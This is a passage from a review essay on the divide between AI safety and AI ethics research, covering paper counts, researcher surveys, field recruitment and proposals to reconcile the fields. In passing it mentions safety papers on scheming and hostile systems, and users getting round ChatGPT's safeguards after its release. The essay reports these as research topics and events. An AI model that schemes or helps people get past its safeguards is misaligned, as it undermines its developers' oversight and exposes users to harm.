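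Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found further evidence of this when they sorted papers by the risks and remedies they cover. In disengaged ethics papers, 17% of the categories came from the safety list, compared with 30% to 39% in the other three modes. In safety papers, the share from the ethics list was 28% for disengaged papers and 56% to 61% for the others. Confrontational papers covered about as much of the other field's subject matter as papers in the other two engaged modes, so knowing that subject matter is evidently not enough to make someone a go-between.

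### What bridging papers leave alone

Papers in all three rarer modes tend to be about which values AI systems should serve and how governments and companies should control these systems. Few cover engineering topics such as resistance to attacks, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and estimates of a model's uncertainty.

Discrimination, for example, appears as a risk in 47% of bridging papers, compared with 35% of disengaged ones. But techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness, which appear in 30% of disengaged papers, are less common in each of the rarer modes. The contrast is starker for transparency, where only two of the 59 bridging papers (3.4%) offer methods for improving it, compared with 18.6% of disengaged papers. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow for the number of comparisons, but they all point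 the same way.

Judging from these papers, brokers mostly bring concepts, policy proposals and criticism from one field to the other. In Burt's terms, this is closer to making each side aware of the other than to transferring a practice. If Maya writes that safety evaluations should consider discrimination, Wei may agree and still not know which tests to run on his model. She would also get little credit from technical colleagues who judge one another by experiments and proofs. Her paper would be more useful to somebody drafting a regulation.

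Public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, is a theme in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. This is odd, because auditing is one of the practical skills AI ethics is best known for. The theme appears in 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, so ethics researchers who write about oversight and AI safety in the same paper tend to do so as critics.

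The scoring rules, however, make technical bridging hard to detect. Using the other field's methods does not count as engagement, and showing that a technical weakness leads to discrimination does not by itself count as integration. Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected features joins the two fields' concerns about as well as anything in this literature, but a paper that presented it without discussing safety and ethics as fields would probably be scored as disengaged. These rules must account for some of the shortage of technical work among bridging papers, because a paper of proofs or experiments has less reason to discuss what the two research communities think of each other.

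Technical and social researchers come closest on evaluation. Three quarters of the 163 papers, in almost equal proportions from each field, deal with what counts as evidence that a system is safe. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann studied probes, small programs that read a language model's internal state to tell whether it represents a sentence as true, and found that a probe might instead be detecting something as simple as whether the sentence contains a negation. Both criticisms are about validity, and either group of researchers could have made either one. But papers about testing are most common in the coexistence group, the papers that don't discuss how the fields differ.

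Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see an opportunity where one field's safeguards can damage what the other is trying to protect. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalized groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. Somebody has to decide who loses out in such trade-offs, and a specialist in one field may not notice that anyone does. A broker who could measure both effects would be useful to both fields, but she would need the technical skills that bridging papers seldom show.

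### Why one count gives 59 and another 609

Roytburg and Miller counted 609 of 6,442 papers (9.5%) as mixed, more than five times the share that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as bridging. Part of the difference comes from where each pair collected papers. Roytburg and Miller searched large conferences on machine learning and language, where a paper can easily cover both attacks on a model and the harm in its answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took ethics papers only from the two specialist conferences.

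Most of the difference probably comes from what each method measured. The keyword search checked whether an abstract contained words from both lists, while the language model classified whole papers by whether they addressed the other field's positions and tied them to their own. An abstract about detecting hate speech that mentions "interpretability" counts as mixed, but if the paper never discusses AI ethics as a field, the model would classify it as disengaged. Even if every coexistence and confrontational paper counted as bridging, the total would be 163, or 4.6%, still less than half the keyword figure.

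The keyword count includes accidental matches, whose authors may not connect anyone. Reading the full texts excludes those matches, but it also leaves out researchers who quietly take a method from one field into the other, whom the keyword count includes and who may be doing the most useful work. Both teams have published their data, so it should be possible to run the two methods on the same papers.

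The two figures also don't show how many people are involved. The 59 papers could be the work of a dozen people who each worked on several, or of several hundred who each worked on one. One of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, a survey of unsolved problems in language model safety, has 38 authors, some of whom may have written only the part on their own speciality.

### A study of bridging by people in favour of it

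Kasirzadeh is one of those 38 authors and also helped write the 2021 paper on harm from language models. She and Gyevnár quote both papers as examples. They argue that bridging is one of the most constructive ways forward, and the names of the modes reflect that view. A researcher who thinks AI safety rests on a mistake might call her own paper "necessary criticism" rather than "radical confrontation". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may undervalue the other modes when bridging would weaken AI governance.

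Their opinions don't invalidate their counts, and researchers who wanted to exaggerate the success of bridging would hardly have reported that it makes up 1.7% of papers. The choice of safety papers is a bigger problem. The ethics papers are everything that two conferences published, while the safety papers come from organizations and people named in earlier surveys. Those organizations include several policy institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff have more reason to write about ethics than engineers do. Safety's lead in bridging rests on 17 papers and might disappear if the list included fewer of these institutes.

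Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category. Some such papers may be in the collection anyway, for instance through Google DeepMind's list of publications. But if researchers who work in both fields use that label for their work, a comparison of safety with ethics will miss many of them.

One result suggests that the fields may be growing closer without a deliberate effort to connect them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar the titles and abstracts of the two collections were in each year and found that the similarity had grown, mostly because safety papers had become more like the average ethics paper. This could be because chatbots with millions of users give safety researchers more present-day harm to write about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention the possibility that researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools to polish their prose.

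### What safety research omits

Silva takes a much harsher view of safety in a November 2026 piece written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. They argue that AI safety cannot protect humanity while it ignores anti-Blackness, by which they mean the devaluing of Black lives that Western societies inherited from slavery and colonialism. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all human beings. On this view, researchers who sort harms into "catastrophe" and "bias" are also deciding whose suffering counts.

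This paper would very likely count as radical confrontation under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's rules. But Silva did most of the work during a fellowship called Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so someone who works between the fields can still write a confrontational paper. Silva and Oduro also said in advance what results would count against them, which many conciliatory papers don't do.

The researchers analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read every title and abstract and kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. A newer version of the model then checked and coded the remaining 8,374 papers, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The researchers used a narrow definition of safety, so their labels differ from Roytburg and Miller's. To check the labels, they ran another company's model on samples. One researcher read every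 case in which the two models disagreed on an important label, and agreed with the study's label in 73% of them.

The results for safety and ethics papers are far apart.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

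Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

The absence of race from safety papers is partly a result of the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, so the model would usually class a paper about racist chatbots as ethics. They say they avoid this problem by also measuring how often safety papers mention race, but that measure still depends on which papers are classed as safety. Their figure of three in 254 is sounder, because the model recorded vocabulary separately from field.

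Nearly nine in ten safety abstracts mention no harm to anyone, and there is modest evidence that the rest omit Black people in particular. About 2.3% of the ethics papers that mention harm to people name Black communities. At that rate, about six of the 246 safety papers that mention such harm would name them, but none do. These counts can't establish the cause. Silva and Oduro trace the omission to the field's intellectual roots, which they connect with eugenics, but the counts would look the same if safety researchers simply preferred problems that they can test on a model without recruiting anybody.

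The study also found that safety researchers at these conferences rarely write about the catastrophes that critics complain about when they call AI safety a distraction. Only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, were about controlling hostile systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

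Silva and Oduro's best example of a missed connection is research on the filters that developers use to stop models from producing abuse. Several teams found that these filters treat speakers of African American English unfairly. The teams presented this as an ethics problem, although it is also a defect in a safety measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want brokers to study this kind of conflict between safeguards. But a researcher who took it to a safety audience would find few precedents. Only two of the 2,182 safety papers discuss race substantially, and one of those uses Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of future AI.

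### When one field outgrows the other

Silva and Oduro also claim that safety is overtaking ethics. From 2020 to 2025, safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 (6.4%), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety's overall lead of 69 papers is small enough that classification errors could account for it. But at the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language, safety led by 1,255 to 836, a gap that such errors are much less likely to explain.

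Ethics grew slightly faster than the ten conferences taken together, so these figures are weak support for the idea that safety displaced it. But the balance between the two fields at the main conferences has changed, and that affects researchers who work in both.

Suppose that Wei's group grows from three safety researchers to nine, all of whom have written with one another, while Ines's group stays at three. Maya now connects 27 cross-field pairs instead of nine, so she looks more important. But her betweenness, as a share of all pairs, falls from 60% to 41%, because most of the new pairs are safety researchers who can reach each other without her. Every cross-field tie has one end in each field, so when safety has three times as many people, the average ethics researcher has three times as many coauthors in the other field as the average safety researcher. Researchers in the smaller field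 therefore become familiar with cross-field collaboration, while it seems unusual to those in the larger one.

A broker's bargaining power also changes as one field outgrows the other. In Simmel's example, a small party that holds the balance between two large ones loses its influence once either wins a majority. Similarly, a large safety field with its own jobs and conferences has less need for someone who can talk to ethics researchers, unless a regulator or employer requires it. Ethics researchers may also suspect that anyone who moves towards the safety field is doing so for the jobs.

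Paper counts are only a rough guide, since they don't measure money or influence, and the balance between the fields varies by conference. The three specialist ethics conferences in 2025 had 377 ethics papers and 27 safety papers, a ratio of 14 to one. At the mainstream conferences, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by only three to two. If Maya wants reviewers who have at least met people from both fields, she will probably find them more easily at the mainstream conferences, although many of the ethics papers there are technical work on privacy by researchers who may never have thought of AI safety as a rival.

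## Surveys and interviews with researchers

Surveys and interviews can reveal things that publications can't, such as a supervisor talking a student out of a project or a researcher keeping quiet about an interest for fear of what colleagues would think. In 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They wanted to know why research on the harm AI does to people so rarely studies people directly, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. They did not ask about brokers, so the evidence on brokers has to come from answers to other questions.

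### Who answered

Bo and colleagues mainly recruited people who had attended a conference for both fields and had some record in research, such as a published paper or a senior post. They added volunteers from social media and people who had written influential papers. Of the 93 participants, 66 worked or studied at universities and seven worked in industry. A third had two years' experience or less.

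As their main research area, 32 respondents chose technical research, 26 chose sociotechnical research, 25 chose governance and 10 chose "normative" research, which means philosophy and ethical theory. The survey listed alignment and interpretability under technical research, and empirical work on ethics and fairness under sociotechnical research, so these two groups roughly correspond to AI safety and AI ethics.

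The correspondence is loose, though. A computer scientist who designs fairness constraints would count as technical, so if she writes a paper with an alignment researcher, she connects ethics with safety without leaving the technical group. An alignment researcher who helps a lawyer draft rules on catastrophic risk crosses disciplines but is still working on safety.

### Who collaborates across disciplines

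Respondents rated how often they collaborated with each of the four areas, from "never" to "always". Technical researchers collaborated less than sociotechnical and governance researchers, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for each). Sociotechnical and governance researchers did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues left the normative group out of the tests because it was so small.

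This suggests that technical researchers willing to work with other disciplines are scarce, and that a broker with technical skills would have more to offer than another social scientist looking for a technical partner. It doesn't necessarily mean that technical researchers dislike researchers in other fields. They may have less need for collaborators, since an engineer can often finish a benchmark alone, while a lawyer who wants to regulate a model needs somebody who understands it.

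Some interviewees wanted more introductions. A normative researcher said it was hard to put people who are curious about human-centred AI in touch with the experts. A sociotechnical researcher thought social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

### What each group counts as evidence

Sociotechnical researchers did more research with human subjects than technical or governance researchers, and were more eager to do it. But every group valued such research more than its current practice would suggest.

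Bo and colleagues also described four risks and asked respondents how useful various methods would be for dealing with each. For biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, the methods included building mathematical fairness constraints into the system and testing whether a transparency feature made human judges fairer. The team estimated how much more useful respondents found the methods that involve people than those that don't. The table adds up these estimates for each kind of risk, in points on a five-point scale.

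| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, present) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (less serious, present) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of languages (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The gap between the groups is a modest 0.32 in every row because the statistical model assumes it is the same for every risk. Technical researchers rated the two kinds of method about equally for extinction and lost programming skills, but preferred research with people for biased decisions.

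Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers "undervalue" research with human subjects. Their survey shows only that the groups value it differently, and a technical researcher could say that sociotechnical researchers overvalue it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they all do such research themselves. Their interviewees also complained about its quality. A governance researcher called existing trials of how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher said that some human studies don't answer their own research question.

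The groups did not differ significantly in how serious they rated the four risks. Overall, respondents rated biased decisions and human extinction as more serious than the other two. Apparently few of them considered extinction a distraction or bias a side issue. Maya would probably get along with most of these respondents, but they are not the colleagues most likely to object to her work.

### Time, money and supervisors

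The survey also asked what had kept respondents from doing research with people. Lack of time had the highest average impact, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The table gives the averages for six other barriers.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance | Normative | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
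| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Worry about publication | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Worry about career | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Research with people can be prohibitively expensive. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned to study how people interact with AI using methods from neuroscience, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon the study after losing a large grant. Getting ethics board approval and finding suitable participants also take time. One researcher had to recruit several times because scammers kept signing up. A researcher who brings these methods into a technical group will probably publish more slowly than their colleagues.

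Worries about publication and careers are the most relevant to standing, and both scored low. This is some evidence that bridging researchers don't generally suffer serious professional harm. But respondents were rating obstacles to a kind of method, and a few people could be in serious trouble even though the averages are low. If a quarter of respondents had answered 4 and everyone else 0, the average would still be 1.

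Four interviewees, all students, described mentors or institutions that opposed research with human participants or saw little value in it. One sociotechnical student, whose advisor mainly wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A technical student in a theoretical group avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". She also found it hard to establish credibility between two fields with incompatible publishing customs.

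These accounts fit the theory that conflicting expectations do most harm at the start of a career, when a researcher depends on a few people. They also show that studies of publications can miss such cases. If the first student's disguise works, a keyword search will classify the student as a technical researcher, and it won't detect the second student's interest because she never did the study.

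Interviewees who do sociotechnical work did not describe open hostility. One said that AI safety was not yet mature enough to treat human studies as an essential part of testing, but this person also reviewed grant proposals and saw funders becoming more willing to support sociotechnical work. The remark that "the safety groups have money and presence" is about the balance of power at a conference and doesn't show that anyone there treated a researcher working in both fields badly.

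### What a survey of willing people can show

People who attend a joint conference already think the other field is worth their time. Bo and colleagues recognize part of this selection problem. They think they reached too few researchers who are sceptical of human studies, and that the real differences between groups are probably larger than they measured. They also suspect that the people who agreed to an interview were unusually favourable to such studies.

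Researchers who tried to work in both fields and gave up are even less likely to be in the sample. Someone who left research after both fields rejected her papers, for example, has little reason to attend a conference on AI safety and ethics. The low scores for career worries therefore come from people who were still working in the area.

The survey also didn't ask how respondents regarded colleagues who work in both fields. An experiment could test this more directly by asking researchers in each field to rate two invented job candidates with the same record, except that one had published some of her papers in the other field. A lower rating for that candidate would be evidence of a penalty, and the experiment wouldn't require finding the people who had left.

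### Getting into AI safety

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how AI safety attracts and keeps its members. They looked at the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

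Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student worried about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity, and decides to spend her career reducing risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. They say many real careers look much like hers.

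The student's initial concern could just as well have led her to AI ethics. If a different group had recruited her, she might have read about biased algorithms and gone to FAccT. Some of the division between the fields may therefore come from which group a student happens to meet first, with the disagreements coming later.

Other researchers came for the funding. In an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who used grants from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund until his exchange collapsed in 2022. According to Ahmed, the professors saw the grants as ordinary research funding and didn't ask about the ideas behind them. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another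 to play down a project's connection with effective altruism. If a broker like Maya accepts such a grant in good faith and Ines hears about its origin from somebody else, Ines may wonder what else Maya hasn't mentioned.

It is less clear how newcomers earn credit once they arrive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, with close-knit networks and its own jargon. Burt expects lasting reputations to form in these conditions. An ethics researcher may have an excellent reputation, but only among people whom nobody in the safety community knows. Her university post may also count for less than she expects. A technical student told Bo and colleagues that safety researchers were probably somewhat prejudiced against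 traditional academia because they think much of the good work comes from elsewhere.

Prize competitions could help an outsider, since an unknown person can presumably win by solving the problem the organizers set. They are less useful to someone who thinks the organizers chose the wrong problem, as many ethics researchers would.

Ahmed, a critic of AI safety, told Hendrix that the field's "manufactured urgency" was leading governments towards policies that might change nothing. Her study appeared in a journal issue on ideology and power in AI. Interviews with people in the field give some support to her team's account of a closely knit community. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked them about the field's mistakes, and one of the answers was "not enough independent thought". The interviewer had looked for a variety of opinions and warned that the sample was not representative.

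A close-knit community may still welcome outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues describe how people join, and much of their account concerns recruitment efforts. To learn whether the community turns away researchers with a background in AI ethics, someone would have to follow several of them as they tried to join.

The evidence on how researchers enter the two fields is one-sided. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded AI ethics to concentrate on safety, and Bo and colleagues did not study recruitment. Some work comes close, such as a 2022 paper by Malik and Malik on how technical practitioners develop critical views, but changing one's views is different from being admitted to a community. AI ethics also has jargon, respected figures and opinions that newcomers are wise not to express too early. A study of AI ethics as critical as Ahmed's might make it look just as closed, and without one it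 is unfair to conclude that safety is harder to enter.

### Becoming the "ethics person"

*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) is a more personal account by three graduate students at Cornell and Stanford who trained in computer science and now do critical research on AI. Over six months, they recorded 16 hours of discussion about feeling out of place among computational AI researchers, and looked for common themes in their notes.

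In one of their stories, students in an introductory data science course were assigned to remove unusual patients from medical records before predicting insurance risk. The three recognized themselves among the patients they had to delete. One question was about how this might harm the patients, but students were still supposed to delete them, and a program graded the result.

At the start of their graduate studies, they learned how armies and police forces could use computer vision research, and asked colleagues whether such work should continue. More senior researchers advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. Some also warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their area, because people might then overlook their technical skills.

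This differs from the penalty for fitting no category, since colleagues would know how to categorize an "ethics person". But the label could carry less prestige and hide the rest of her work. The theoretical student who avoided human studies had a similar fear. In both cases, a researcher with technical training expected one kind of work to cast doubt on her ability in the other. If such fears are common, researchers may avoid bridging work without ever having been rejected for it.

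Raman and colleagues eventually found a group of critical scholars at Stanford's education school. They felt at ease in a reading group there because people spoke more slowly, explained their assumptions and welcomed criticism. In the paper under discussion, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics and attack several of the movements from which AI safety grew. A safety researcher might have felt less comfortable in that discussion. The three students had found people who agreed about what mattered, an advantage sociologists expect from a close group rather than from a position between groups.

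Their account doesn't concern AI safety laboratories, and they say it is not a general theory. To protect the people involved, they leave out details such as the type of laboratory and the subfield, so readers can't check how typical the events were. They report warnings, discomfort and a fear of dismissal, but no lost job or rejected paper that they blame on their interests.

### Rejection and exit

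In the interview with Hendrix, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that includes Ahmed's study, said that they had collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. A conference had rejected one of Burrell's own. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had told authors not to "name power", or had complained that a paper was too negative about the community or generalized too much about people.

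These reports are first-hand, but they come from critics of AI research rather than from researchers who combine safety with ethics. The reviewers may also have been right, since sweeping generalization is a normal reason to reject a paper. The researcher who had to abandon the $300,000 study reported losing funding, but the account doesn't connect the loss with working across fields.

Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement behind AI safety, often working on safety itself, before turning to AI ethics and social justice. Torres, now one of the movement's harshest critics, described this as a change of perspective. Torres seems to have left AI safety because of that change rather than a loss of standing.

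The best direct evidence of marginalization concerns what happens before publication. Students say that supervisors discouraged them, that institutions saw little value in their methods, and that they hid or avoided work that might damage their credibility. Most of these accounts are about research with human subjects or criticism of AI rather than work on both catastrophic risk and present harms, so they are only indirect evidence about researchers who work in both fields. They are even weaker evidence that the two fields reject these researchers' papers more often than those of comparable specialists, keep these researchers out of their main venues, or drive them out of research. Bo and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Raman and colleagues give reasons to suspect such treatment but did not measure it.

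## Proposals to join the two fields and how each side answered them

Since 2018, researchers have published several kinds of proposals for joining AI safety and AI ethics, including new ways to describe the divide, agreements that could work across it, and ways to bring one field's concerns into the other. Critics have attacked the fields, and sometimes the whole idea of reconciling them, but they have said much less about the particular proposals.

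### Near-term and long-term

The early proposals described the divide in terms of time. In 2018, Seth Baum wrote about reconciling "presentists", who want to focus on existing AI and its near successors, with "futurists", who care more about the radically transformative AI that might follow. A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities" and called for a bridge between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss both articles in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They share the aim but think the vocabulary causes some of the trouble, having found that writers use the two labels for four different things.

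| Dimension | What "near-term" may mean | What "long-term" may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems that exist or soon will | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Effects on society now | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that researchers understand fairly well | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Harm on a very large scale |

Each of these is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near on one and far on another. For example, a welfare algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who place most of their own work in this area, argue that researchers neglect such questions when they think in terms of two camps.

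Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of a quarrel that the labels made worse. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the real disagreement was about whether work on the danger was important and feasible today.

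Better labels can clear up that kind of misunderstanding, but not a difference in priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the divide comes from a tension between working on the most extreme problems and working on the most certain ones. If Wei cares most about the size of a possible disaster and Ines most about the evidence for it, the four dimensions will help them say exactly where they disagree, but they may still have no reason to write a paper together.

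### Agreeing without the same reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two groups cooperate on policy before settling their dispute. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people accept the same practical measure for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one precedent.

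Researchers in both fields can support a law limiting AI that secretly steers people's opinions, for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want the limits because companies and governments already use surveillance to influence behaviour. A safety researcher may fear that a future regime could use such tools to make its own values permanent. Stix and Maas point out that campaigners focused on near-term and long-term concerns had already worked together for years on military uses of AI.

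They support their case with historical examples. In 1975, scientists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on clear goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Their example of failure is nanotechnology, where a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

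Three selected cases can't establish that unity brings influence. The successful groups also had an easier task, since the opponents of anti-missile systems already wanted the same thing. The nanotechnology case is the closest parallel to AI safety and AI ethics, and it only shows the harm a quarrel may do.

Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to their own proposal. An agreement without shared reasons can break down unexpectedly. Suppose Wei and Ines campaign together for a law that makes companies test their models before release. When a regulator asks which tests should come first, Wei wants tests for dangerous capabilities, Ines wants tests for discrimination, and they haven't agreed on how to choose. Stix and Maas add that a hasty agreement may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. A vague one, such as a statement that developers should be responsible,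 would stifle debate without changing anything. They credit an anonymous reviewer with prompting this discussion, so the proposal received at least one substantive answer before it was published.

### Bringing ethics into safety

Other researchers tried to change what safety research covers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from the 2016 engineering agenda with failures of real systems. Raji and Dobbe probably wrote it around 2020, the date of the newest works they cite. Both were at the AI Now Institute, a centre for critical research on the technology industry.

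One of the three problems is how a system can learn by trial and error without doing harm. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to supervise operators, which a safety researcher might have thought was missing and tried to design. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A safety feature also went unused in a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, when the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much to react in time.

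Raji and Dobbe also use the example of Netflix, which ran a competition to improve its recommendations and whose subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. The 2016 agenda defined an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not expect. Raji and Dobbe object that a designer may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on somebody else. A defender of the agenda could reply that this is misconduct rather than an accident, and that a list of engineering problems need not include it. Raji and Dobbe would say that the definition then assumes a benevolent designer, which is what they question.

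Their third case is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When results from a few dozen patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, led doctors to treat that disease with a new drug, Watson did not change its recommendations. No doctor had become confident enough to use it on patients by the time the programme closed.

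None of these systems could have outwitted its operators, so a safety researcher might doubt how much we can learn from them about future systems that could. The Uber case is the hardest to dismiss, because any method for supervising a powerful AI will also depend on whether a company's managers use it.

Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms* made a related complaint in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues cite it among the works that identified a "sociotechnical gap" in safety testing, which their three-layer scheme is meant to close. They also stress that the layers affect one another. For instance, the people who label training data bring their own opinions to it, so society influences a model's capabilities.

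A laboratory can more easily adopt a testing scheme than agree to share power. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation always involves value judgements, such as what to measure and how safe is safe enough. But a company could run tests at all three layers and still make those judgements by itself, so better tests only partly address Lazar and Nelson's question of who sets the terms of safety.

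### Bringing catastrophic risk into ethics

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes the opposite approach and treats the harms that ethics researchers study as a possible route to catastrophe. In the "decisive" hypothesis, which she considers the conventional view, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

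Suppose that fake videos have destroyed trust in elections, automation has left many people poor and angry, and governments depend on software that nobody can check. Even if no AI system had goals of its own, a cyberattack on the power grid that a more stable country would survive might then bring down several institutions at once, because each relies on the others.

Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk. Hinton said that, unlike his own concerns, those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this distinction is less clear, because discrimination, surveillance and misinformation may be part of existential risk. Stix and Maas had earlier made a more limited version of this argument, that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be to advanced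 AI.

The argument has weak points for readers in both fields. A safety researcher could object that a gradual decline gives people time to respond, and that an irrecoverable collapse is far worse than the disruptions before it. Kasirzadeh answers that failures can reinforce one another until they pass a critical threshold, but she leaves locating such thresholds to other work. Until they are located, it is hard to tell which social harms belong in the argument. An ethics researcher might object that unfair treatment in hospitals matters even if it never endangers civilization, and that calling it an existential risk makes its importance depend on the other field's priorities. One can accept the accumulative hypothesis without ranking harms this way, but a funder who cares only about extinction might well do so.

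### Objections from AI ethics

The people who reject these proposals most thoroughly see nothing worth bridging. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of the essay by Bristow and colleagues, reports that some people oppose reconciliation or deny that both sides have something of value. Its example of the view that worries about extinction have no value is a post in which the linguist Emily Bender calls talk of a "schism" between the fields ahistorical. Someone who holds that view will see a paper that combines the two agendas as a concession to mistaken worries.

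Another objection is that bridging serves technology companies. Talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound immensely powerful, which may help the company attract staff and investors and shape regulation. Bristow and colleagues accept much of this and warn that academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. They think most people would support bridging if it came with reasonable concessions, such as the safety side acknowledging that its warnings benefit technology companies, but they offer no survey to support this.

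Stix and Maas answer the fear of lending legitimacy to speculation more practically, by recommending policies that make sense even if AI never becomes much more capable. An ethics researcher could support limits on manipulation, for example, without endorsing any forecast about superintelligence. But some policies, such as a ban on training systems above a certain size, are much harder to defend without a forecast.

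Émile Torres has argued that the alliance would not last, because the people who now want to slow AI down share their origins with those who want to speed it up and will join the race once they think they know how to control the result. Häggström considers this partly plausible, since the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement on the risk of extinction and kept racing. But he thinks spending the remaining time on assigning blame is defeatist, and he regards the people who want no restrictions at all as the common opponent.

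Häggström cites a post by the blogger Scott Alexander to show what the two fields have in common. Alexander wrote it two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when users had already got round the safeguards meant to block drug recipes and racist abuse. He concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them have the same problem, because the leading companies can't control their systems.

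This is a good argument for the cases it covers. But Raji and Dobbe complain that safety research already focuses too much on the developer's control, and their Netflix case involves a harm that better control would not have prevented. Many ethics researchers want to know who controls the company, and an alliance aimed only at making AI obedient will not answer that question.

### Objections from AI safety

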